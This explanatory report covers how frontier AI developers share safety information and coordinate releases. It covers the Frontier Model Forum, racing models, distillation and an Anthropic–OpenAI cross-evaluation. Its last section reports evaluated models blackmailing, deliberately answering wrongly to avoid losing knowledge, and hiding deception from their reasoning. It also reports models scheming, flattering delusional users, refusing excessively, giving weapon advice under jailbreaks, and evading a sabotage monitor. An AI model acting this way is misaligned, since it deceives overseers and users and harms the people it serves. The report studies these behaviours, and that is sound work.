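# How frontier AI developers share safety information and coordinate releases, and how to tell whether it works

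## What coordination between AI developers means and why it is hard

A small number of companies train the most capable AI systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also train large models. Developers outside the United States include Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and DeepSeek in China. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability, so the group changes as models improve. These companies compete for customers, engineers and computer chips, but they also share some risks. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, or an autonomous program built on it might break into computers without authorisation. If that happened, the public probably wouldn't blame only the company responsible.

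AI companies might coordinate mostly on deployment decisions: whether to make a model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. Deployment includes use inside the company, since staff may work with a model long before any customer sees it. A hold is a decision to delay, restrict or stop a release or a training run for safety reasons. Anthropic announced one on 30 November 2026. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed pre-training of the next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Smaller research runs continued. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted stronger safeguards first. OpenAI's leaders published a statement a few hours later, but it was about limiting how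 far a future AI should exceed human intelligence, not about delaying a training run. Anthropic's hold was therefore not yet coordination, because only one company had committed to it.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Companies can also exchange information without any of them changing a decision. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's non-profit for safety work, distinguishes three activities in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety-relevant knowledge that runs in several directions, between developers or between developers and others. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to an authority that a defined event has happened, and a law or an agreement usually requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage from an incident and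 recovering from it, which the affected company's own engineers, lawyers and security staff normally lead.

Suppose a company discovers a prompt that gets past the safeguards of several companies' models. Telling the other companies is information sharing. If someone has already used the prompt and the harm meets a legal threshold, notifying the regulator is incident reporting. Closing the accounts that used it and fixing the safeguards is incident response.

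Mixing up these three causes problems. If a warning to rivals automatically created a duty to report to the government, companies would warn each other less. Companies also need a voluntary channel for near misses that are worth knowing about but fall below any sensible reporting threshold. And a duty to report does not give anyone the staff to act on the reports. The Frontier Model Forum makes all these points and also asks for narrow definitions of a reportable incident. That preference deserves some caution because the Forum's member companies would have to do the reporting, but the three-way distinction doesn't depend on it.

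### Four degrees of coordination

Parallel conduct is similar behaviour by several companies without any agreement between them. For example, petrol stations on the same road may all raise their prices on the same morning because the wholesale price went up, without discussing it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes nine hours on 12 September 2026 in which the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development. Shared alarm could explain this, as could each lab reading what the others had just posted. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) covers an antitrust suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The timing alone cannot settle whether there was an agreement, and the endorsements do not show that any lab actually held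 back development.

Exchanging information involves more coordination, because the companies deal with each other. Six developers signed a voluntary agreement to do this through the Forum in March 2025. Each can read what the others send and still release whatever it likes.

Under a common rule, companies accept the same standard and apply it separately. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed an accord with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to have an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Two companies could meet both deadlines and still release their models whenever they chose. A common rule also applies only to the companies that sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic joined a separate declaration, the Paris Call for AI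 Safety and Security, but Google and Meta had not signed it when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

In a joint decision, companies agree on what each of them will do. One proposed example, listed in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), is an agreement to pause development if a model crosses certain safety thresholds, which would give the companies time to investigate. Such an agreement would limit each company's freedom the most and attract the most attention from competition authorities.

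The degrees are ordered by how much independence the companies give up. A higher degree does not necessarily bring more safety, because one well-timed warning about a vulnerability could prevent more harm than a common rule that nobody enforces.

### Why a company that would rather hold may still release

Suppose two companies have each finished a model but are not sure it is safe. Each must choose whether to hold or release its model without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one company's payoffs in two versions of this situation, and the other company's payoffs are symmetric.

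| One company's choice | Rival holds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Hold (both games) | 3 | 0 |
| Release, in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Release, in the Stag Hunt | 2 | 1 |

In both games the companies do better if both hold (3 each) than if both release (1 each), and a company that holds alone gets nothing. The games differ only in what a company gets by releasing while its rival holds.

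In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a company that releases while its rival holds earns 4. If the rival holds with probability p, holding earns 3p on average and releasing earns 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Releasing therefore earns exactly 1 more, whatever p is. Even a company that is 99% certain its rival will hold does better by releasing, so assurance, meaning credible evidence that the rival will hold, doesn't change its decision.

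In the Stag Hunt, the company that releases alone earns only 2, perhaps because customers distrust a model that a competitor thought too risky to ship. The expected payoff from holding is still 3p, but the expected payoff from releasing is now 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding is better when 3p > p + 1, which means p is above one half. At p = 0.4 the company expects 1.2 from holding and 1.4 from releasing, so it releases. At p = 0.6 it expects 1.8 from holding and 1.6 from releasing, so it holds. The two cases differ only in what the company believes about its rival. Two companies that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore both release if each doubts that the other will hold.

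Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires somebody to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty of more than 1 for a company that releases alone. In the Stag Hunt, evidence that the other company will cooperate can be enough. These payoffs are invented, and real companies do not know which game they are in. They also meet more than once, so a company that releases alone may face retaliation later, which makes doing so less attractive.

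Some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race react to one another. In the study *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Neither of the study's preregistered predictions held up. Changing the maximum risk between 0.6 and 0.9 made no significant difference to unsafe choices, and participants' measured appetite for risk did not predict those choices. The history of play and each person's position in the race did matter. That result comes from exploratory analysis of an artificial game, so it is suggestive at most, but it counts against the idea that only unusually reckless people choose unsafe development.

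### When knowing more about a rival makes things worse

It is tempting to conclude that developers should tell each other as much as possible. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a reason to doubt it. They modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, with these assumptions:

- Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random, uniformly between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
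- Each team picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so caution costs speed.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

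They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone, under three states of knowledge.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. Lowering safety also adds a risk of ε if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), and teams take full precautions once µ reaches en.

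If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team bases its safety level only on its lead over the runner-up, Δ, and sets it at Δ/e, capped at 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, the weak teams take the risks.

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, about 33% when each team knows only its own, and about 42% when all capabilities are public. Ignorance is always the safest state in the model, but private knowledge can be riskier than public knowledge. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 50% under ignorance, about 78% with private knowledge and about 67% with public knowledge.

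How widely this result applies depends on what the model leaves out. The model has a single finish line, and the teams choose only once. More important, it includes only information about capability, so no team can learn whether another is being careful and adjust its own caution in response. Armstrong and colleagues note in passing that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams would need for any agreement.

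Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from that trust. Writing from OpenAI, they treated responsible development as a collective action problem, one in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each expects to do better by defecting. Cooperation in their sense means keeping up an acceptable investment in safety, and the companies go on competing in everything else. Their payoff table is a general form of the one above. Call the payoffs a for mutual cooperation, b for cooperating alone, c for defecting alone and d for mutual defection. A company should cooperate when

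p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

When a is larger than c and d is larger than b, this rearranges to p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)), and the threshold for the Stag Hunt is again one half. People can try to change each of these terms. If the reward for holding alone were 0.5 instead of 0, the necessary confidence would fall from one half to one third. Lowering the reward for releasing alone from 2 to 1 would have the same effect. Askell and colleagues accordingly name five things that favour cooperation: trust that others will cooperate, a large gain from mutual cooperation, little to lose from cooperating alone, little to gain from defecting alone, and a bad outcome if everyone defects.

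Openness can build trust. A company that explains its release decisions, lets outsiders examine its systems or admits visitors to its laboratory gives rivals a reason to raise their estimate of p. Companies can become more open in small steps, so that neither side risks much at each step. Askell and colleagues don't ask for full openness, since some information would help people misuse the systems. They agree with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that a close race makes cooperation harder, and they don't think trust is always enough. They compare the US nuclear industry's inspection body, which observers generally consider a success, with the chemical industry's weaker self-regulation programme, and suggest that the nuclear body may do better because a government regulator can monitor it and impose sanctions.

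Their argument has weaknesses too. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also treat cooperation as a yes-or-no choice that rivals can observe correctly, though they concede that in practice it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) somewhat complicates the distinction between dangerous knowledge of a rival's capability and helpful knowledge of its conduct. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both equilibria, much as in the Stag Hunt, and when the risk is high, restraint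 is the only equilibrium. In one worked example from the intermediate range, a small difference in payoff is enough to keep a race going. A leader whose rival never slows down earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races at once, compared with 0.3396 if it slows down for a while.

They then let the firms hide their progress until deployment, so a firm can race in secret until its rival finds out. If a cautious firm advances at half the speed of a racing one and the rival takes six months to find out, the racing firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. It keeps that lead even if the rival then responds immediately. At intermediate risk, firms continue to hold back only if the delay is short enough. In the table, secrecy moves the reward for racing while the other firm holds back from 2 towards 4, which can turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

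Knowing how capable a rival's unreleased model is can thus either increase or reduce risk. If the companies haven't agreed to hold back, the leader learns how close the runner-up is, and so how much caution would lose it the lead. If they have agreed, each can see whether the other is keeping its word, early enough to respond. Outside assessors with access to both companies might confirm whether they are complying without revealing much about how close they are. A warning about a security flaw is different because the recipient can fix its own model whatever its rival releases. Whether sharing reduces risk therefore depends more on the kind of information and what the companies can do with it than on how much they exchange.

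## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to support safety research, identify good practices, and build secure channels for companies, governments, and others to exchange information about AI risks. Twenty months later, the members signed an agreement to use such a channel among themselves.

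The Forum needed staff and members before it could reach an agreement. Its founders announced an executive director in October 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the list in the Forum's *Publications*. The legal work then took about a year. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on 28 March 2025, the members' lawyers and technical experts had to settle what the companies could share and which legal protections they needed.

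In the meantime the Forum took a simpler step and arranged for researchers at the other companies to hear about work that Anthropic and OpenAI had published. Anthropic's work described several jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards, and OpenAI's reported on threats it had detected. This was useful practice, but it required little of the two companies because both were publishing the material anyway.

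### Members and outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company that wants to join has to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model released in November 2026 would therefore have to beat the models that were already in wide use in November 2025, so its developer could be most of a year behind the leaders and still qualify.

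Besides capability, the 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires at least three years of financial support and a safety record, including review processes that can delay or suspend a release.

SpaceXAI is the most obvious absentee from the Forum. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies for managing severe risks. Six are the Forum's members. The other six are xAI (now SpaceXAI), the chip maker Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42, although having a policy does not prove that a company's models are near the frontier. Mistral and DeepSeek are neither members nor on the list.

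Outsiders can read whatever the Forum publishes, and some use it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cites the Forum's best practices on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But outsiders don't have access to the private channel, so a warning about a new jailbreak can reach all six members and never reach SpaceXAI, even if the jailbreak also works on its models.

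### What members may share, and what they may do with it

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A company might share the identity of a suspected attacker, the method of attack or technical traces that would help others recognise it.
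- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

A company's plan to delay a release doesn't fit any of these categories, and nothing the Forum has published suggests that members use the channel to agree on delays.

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses of shared information. A company may use it to detect threats, monitor for misuse, prepare for incidents, evaluate models, strengthen safeguards, repair weaknesses in its own systems, do safety research, write internal safety policies and train models more safely. Safer training can include generating artificial examples that correct a known gap. Every use has to serve safety or security, so a company can't use a rival's jailbreak data simply to make its own product more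 capable.

This limit matters most for capabilities of concern. A warning that an unreleased model can break into computers on its own may help rivals prepare safety tests, but they also learn from it how far the developer has got. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model, that kind of knowledge adds risk. Planning a launch date isn't among the nine uses, but a rule about purposes does little to stop people who have read the warning from remembering it when their company next discusses its schedule.

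### How a warning travels between companies

Suppose Anthropic discovers a prompt that gets past the safeguards on several developers' models. The agreement covers the prompt because it is a vulnerability, but doesn't require Anthropic to share it. The Forum wants such material to reach the teams that build the defences, who could then add the prompt to their tests or adjust their filters.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, describes the exchange as secure and confidential. It says the Forum's legal and technical infrastructure protects intellectual property and keeps the exchange within antitrust law. Intellectual property is a concern because a good bug report may reveal how a company's filters work or what its unreleased model can do. The restrictions on use presumably provide some of the protection,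 but the Forum hasn't explained what provides the rest.

Much of the mechanism is secret:

- The text of the agreement is not public.
- The Forum doesn't publish the warnings themselves or say who sent them.
- It hasn't explained whether its own staff receive a warning first, whether every member gets every warning, or whether recipients can see where one came from.
- It has published no deadline for sending a warning or acting on one.
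- It hasn't described any penalty for using information outside the permitted purposes.

Because sharing is voluntary, a member could read everyone else's warnings and send none of its own. The others might notice and stop trusting it, but no outsider would know.

### The results the Forum claims

The February 2026 update contains the most detail about results. In it, the Frontier Model Forum reports that its members have successfully shared the information the agreement covers, including vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The update gives no example involving a dangerous capability. The Forum has also used the channel to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker, such as a request to explain how a piece of malicious software works.

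Three months later, in its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results promising and claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified before a House subcommittee on 4 June (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He listed the creation of the channel among the Forum's achievements, urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of building new ones, and confirmed that all six members had joined what he called a voluntary "side agreement".

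None of these three documents gives the number of items shared, the delay between a discovery and a warning, or a specific fix. "Concrete improvements" could mean one repaired filter or several hundred. The claims all come from the organisation that runs the channel. They may well be true, but an outsider can't tell how much difference the channel has made.

One independent test gives a rough idea of how uneven the members' defences were. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July, the safety non-profit FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its jailbreak attempts, but it estimated that SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. Google had belonged to the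 Forum from the start, so membership hadn't brought every model up to the same level of protection.

The result doesn't show that the channel failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was already one of the leading models at the start of 2026, and Google's safeguards might have been even weaker without the warnings it received. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already used in their products. Some of the gap may therefore have come from companies not adopting known measures, and more warnings wouldn't have closed that part.

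The Forum had published no further update on the channel by 10 September 2026, so its documents don't show whether members used it during that summer's incidents involving AI agents. Its next relevant release, in November, was *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which sets out a method for rating jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how broad that capability is, and how easy they are to use and to discover. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the method to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for ordinary software flaws.

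A security executive at Amazon said that until then there had been no agreed way to assess how serious a bypass was, so members had been exchanging jailbreaks without a common scale for deciding which to fix first. The framework could make future warnings easier to act on, but the Forum still has to test whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly. The Forum is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026.

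The release quotes representatives of five members but nobody from Meta, though this doesn't establish what part Meta played in the work. It names no new members. In February the Forum said it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on expansion. The Forum hasn't announced a participant or a result from the pilot, so the channel still connects the same six companies that signed in March 2025.

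### Sharing evidence of distillation

The best-documented use of the channel concerns rivals copying the members' models through adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and companies routinely do it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It is adversarial when a company uses another company's model, at scale and against its terms of service.

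The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several ways to train one model, the student, to copy another, the teacher. An operator can ask the teacher to show its reasoning on thousands of hard problems, then train the student on the answers. They can also ask the teacher to improve weak arguments, or to grade answers and explain the marks. Another method trains a separate program to tell the two models' answers apart, then adjusts the student until the program no longer can. Honest users make many of the same requests, which makes copying hard to detect.

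Pooling evidence could help, for example, when an operator spreads requests over accounts at three companies and no single company sees enough of them to become suspicious. If the accounts share a payment method or an unusual pattern of prompts, the companies may be able to recognise the operation together.

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect these attempts, particularly from China. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The report did not name Amazon, Meta or Microsoft as participants or specify what data the companies exchanged. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a national security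 think tank in Washington, treated the news as a joint announcement by the three companies, although only OpenAI had spoken on the record.

The companies have a plausible safety argument. A student model can acquire much of its teacher's ability without the safeguards. If the student's developer then releases it openly, anyone can use it for an attack, and the original company can't stop them by closing their account. Meserole made this point to Congress and added that foreign governments might use distilled models against the United States. However, *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, a policy institute that favours government intervention, calls industry defences necessary but insufficient. It cites Anthropic's observation that large-scale distillation still takes a lot of computing power, which export controls on chips could restrict.

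The commercial interest is at least as clear. Bloomberg cited a person familiar with US officials' findings who said unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley labs billions of dollars in annual profit. The boundary between acceptable and unacceptable distillation is also largely commercial. In testimony to a Senate committee, Toner (2026) described some researchers' use of distillation as largely accepted provided they aren't building a competitor to the company whose model they use. A safety rule would instead depend on what the student model can do and whether it has adequate safeguards.

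Two hypothetical cases would help tell these motives apart. In the first, a foreign company copies a model's abilities, adds strong safeguards and sells its version for less, which threatens the original developer's profits but poses little threat to safety. In the second, a hobbyist distils a model's hacking ability and releases the result for free, without safeguards and without taking any customers. If the companies warned each other about the hobbyist as readily as about the competitor, that would be good evidence that they cared about safety for its own sake. No public information shows how they would treat either case.

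Distillation is probably the easiest subject for rivals to share information about. If OpenAI tells Google about a group of suspicious accounts and Google blocks them, a competitor to both companies gets less training data. OpenAI benefits even if Google never shares anything in return. The incentives differ for other kinds of warning.

| Information | What sharing does for the sender | Public evidence of sharing |
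|---|---|---|
| Signs of distillation | Helps it against a common competitor | OpenAI confirmed taking part |
| A jailbreak that works on several models | Costs little and may bring help with a fix | The Forum reports that members shared collections of jailbreaks |
| A flaw found only in a rival's model | Helps the rival | No named example from the channel |
| A dangerous ability in its own unreleased model | Reveals its progress and may attract scrutiny | No named example from the channel |

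The distillation case shows that fierce competitors can work together through the Forum when it suits them. It gives little evidence of whether they would share a warning that helped public safety but hurt the sender's business. Legal uncertainty can discourage sharing even when it benefits the companies. FDD warned that exchanging user data might cause antitrust problems, and Meserole asked for clearer guidance on distillation in particular.

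Cooperation against DeepSeek may also make it harder to open the channel to Chinese developers. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of free-riding on American models, and the three companies are gathering evidence about Chinese developers in general. They are unlikely to invite DeepSeek into the channel, even to warn it about a jailbreak that could help someone make a weapon.

### Why the Forum wants secrecy, and why critics object

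The Forum argues that a narrow channel is more likely to survive, because companies will stop contributing if they expect a warning to lead to a fine, a lawsuit or an advantage for a rival. A broad channel could also make important warnings harder to notice among minor ones. Keeping to a few well-defined subjects lets the Forum connect the engineers who work on the same problem. On this view, the channel should be judged by whether its warnings are useful, and sending more of them might make it worse.

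Some of the information is also dangerous to publish. For example, publishing a jailbreak before companies have fixed it would help attackers. The Forum has tried to sort safety information by sensitivity. Its *Annual Report* (2025) describes a three-tier scheme for biological safety test results, under which companies publish some results, share others only with trusted experts and keep the rest to themselves.

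Critics object that industry bodies range from powerful, independent institutions to easy publicity, and that the agreement's existence doesn't show where the Forum falls in that range. They want to know who controls the Forum, how much money it has, what its activities have achieved and how it would enforce the agreement. They don't necessarily want the jailbreaks published.

The Forum's annual report lists a six-person board with one executive from each member, most of them in policy or public affairs roles. Revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or half a million dollars per member on average. The money comes from members' fees, so the companies whose conduct the agreement is meant to improve also fund and oversee the Forum. That is a good reason to want someone else to check the Forum's claims, though it doesn't make them false. Neither the report nor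 the later documents explain how the Forum would enforce the agreement.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on his time leading FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, to describe how developers respond when outside researchers report flaws. He says they listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act at all. Companies might treat a warning from another Forum member with more urgency, or they might treat it in much the same way. The new rating framework could reduce arguments over severity, but a common rating doesn't oblige anyone to fix the flaw by a certain date.

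The Forum has good reason to keep the contents of warnings secret, but much less reason to keep secret how well the channel performs. An attacker would gain little from learning, to use invented figures, that members exchanged 40 warnings in a year or that half of them led to a fix within two weeks. Publishing such numbers carries some risk, because members might send trivial warnings to improve them, and with only six companies a detailed breakdown could reveal who had a problem. But an independent reviewer could still read the records in confidence and report on whether the channel works.

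The Frontier Model Forum's founders planned to include outsiders. In their launch text, *Our purpose*, they promised to set up an advisory board within months, with members from a range of backgrounds. A 2024 version of the Forum's *Our mission* page still referred to an advisory board as a future body. By September 2026, the page mentioned only the operating board, whose members all represent the companies.

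## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The Forum's members keep their warnings private, but two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published the results of safety tests on each other's models. Each company ran its own tests in June and early July 2025, and both released their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) reports its own under almost the same title.

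### How the pilot worked

Anthropic tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which are reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which can work either way. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's testing tools didn't work with the interface o3-pro needed. GPT-5 wasn't available until August, after the tests had ended.

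All six models were already on the market, and both companies reached them through the API, the interface that outside programmers use to send requests to a model. An ordinary customer could have attempted much of the same testing. For these tests, though, each company relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside its models and would have interrupted the testing. This let the testers see what the models themselves would do. The results therefore don't show what a user of ChatGPT or the Claude app would have seen, since those products can have extra instructions and filters.

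The companies exchanged results before publishing them. Bowman and colleagues say the purpose was to avoid major misunderstandings about how to use each other's models. Anthropic's report doesn't say whether either company changed anything after seeing the criticism of its models.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic mainly tested how models tended to act in difficult situations. A version of Claude Opus 4 trained to help with any request played the user, invented a setting with files and tools, and talked to the model under test, using 250 different starting instructions. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model was being tested.

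Neither company's models appeared to be seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with harmful requests more readily than Anthropic had expected when their instructions encouraged it. They gave detailed advice on making drugs and bombs and on planning terrorist attacks, usually in response to a direct request. In one conversation about a 68-year-old widow who had asked for a steady income, GPT-4.1 proposed putting 55% of her money into shares, including heavily leveraged funds, and calculated that the firm's annual fees would rise from about 0.97% to around 3%. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, but often helped less fully and needed a more elaborate pretext.

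OpenAI's o3 did as well as Claude or better on most of these tests. Its main fault was excessive caution. It inappropriately refused requests in about 4% of the extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In a separate set of fictional scenarios that gave models an opportunity for blackmail, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had modified those scenarios for the two reasoning models, so the rates aren't comparable with its figures for other models.

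All the Anthropic and OpenAI models tested, except OpenAI's o3, were sycophantic to some degree, meaning they agreed with or flattered users too much. In the worst cases, they encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this especially often. They tended to suggest getting help at first, then start encouraging the user's beliefs after a few more messages.

Claude also did much better at secret sabotage, a test in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without a second model noticing the harmful one. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to how well the models could work with Anthropic's tools, which didn't preserve the OpenAI models' reasoning from one step to the next. They judged every model's success rate too low for acute concern.

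### What OpenAI found

OpenAI tested whether models resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, schemed, and kept following their operators' instructions when users tried to override them. Claude did very well on the last of these. In a test where a user tried to extract a secret password, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly.

For one jailbreak test, OpenAI disguised 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 ways each, making about 1,200 prompts. Both Claude models were most vulnerable to a very simple trick, asking how people had done something harmful in the past. They scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini overall, but after reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by their automatic grader. For example, a simulated landlord wanted help hiding discrimination against tenants. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful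 ways to choose tenants and explained the landlord's legal duties, but the grader marked this as a failure.

The Claude models did worst on factual questions that had to be answered without searching the web, refusing as many as 70% of them. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more facts.

The scheming tests put models in 13 situations in which they could gain something by breaking a rule or lying. In one, an agent could get access to a restricted tool only by promising not to use it. OpenAI ran each situation 100 times per model. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning turned on had higher rates. Overall rates were almost the same for the two companies' models.

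When o3 planned to lie, it usually said so plainly in its written reasoning. In one run, it decided to answer some questions wrongly because it believed a high score would lead the company to remove some of its knowledge. Opus 4, by contrast, often avoided mentioning lying in its reasoning even when it went on to mislead, which would make its deception harder for a monitor to catch.

### Why the results don't rank the companies

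Both companies warned against precise comparisons, and the details of the tests bear them out.

| | Anthropic's main behavioural tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's reasoning | Off | On in most cases |
| Origin of the tests | In-house tools built and tuned around Claude | In-house tests, many developed against OpenAI's models |
| Known distortion | OpenAI's models had to use tools in an unfamiliar format | The grader misjudged Claude's careful answers more often |

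The results for "Claude Opus 4" often describe two different configurations. The difference matters because Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning than without it in OpenAI's tests. Each developer's familiarity with its own models can also affect the results. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in calling tools in about 6% of Anthropic's conversations, almost certainly because Anthropic had designed the format for Claude. OpenAI's tests could put its own models at a disadvantage, because testers had searched for weaknesses in those models and then replayed the same attacks on Claude.

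Even Anthropic's own methods gave conflicting results. Its main tests favoured o3, and Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that o3 had behaved most robustly. But when Anthropic gave a second automated tester 50 open-ended sessions with each model to look for bad behaviour, o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models.

Some comparisons also depend on a judgement about how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. On a second set of factual questions, OpenAI found that o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, although the Claude models answered far fewer questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while a bold one answers 90 and gets 45 right and 45 wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses half a point, the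 bold model scores 22.5 and the cautious one 7.5. If a wrong answer loses 2 points instead, the bold model scores −45 and the cautious one −15, so the cautious model ranks higher.

Averages can also hide differences between models. A model that schemes about 8% of the time on average might scheme every time in one of the 13 situations and never in the others, or about 8% of the time in every situation. The first pattern is one serious flaw that the developer might be able to fix, while the second is a general tendency. OpenAI therefore also counted the situations in which each model's rate was zero, below 5% or below 50%.

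### What the pilot achieved

The pilot produced named examples of one company telling another about flaws in its models, which the Forum's public record lacks. Each company got free testing in return, and the public could read the results. OpenAI also checked its grader and reported that the grader had scored Claude unfairly, which is modest evidence that a competitor can assess a rival honestly.

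But the companies took little commercial risk. They had already released every model in the exercise, so no finding could delay a launch, and neither had agreed to withdraw a model if the results were bad. Government institutes had already tested models before release. According to NIST, the US standards agency, American and British testers gave OpenAI their findings on o1 before the company released it. Of the four degrees of coordination, the pilot reached only an exchange of information, plus an agreement on when to publish it.

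It's also hard to find a change to a model that either company credits to the pilot. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1, but said only that it had tested that model after the exercise. OpenAI reported similar improvements in GPT-5 and credited them partly to its own new training method. It said Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing priorities, so the pilot may have confirmed what OpenAI was already doing without changing it.

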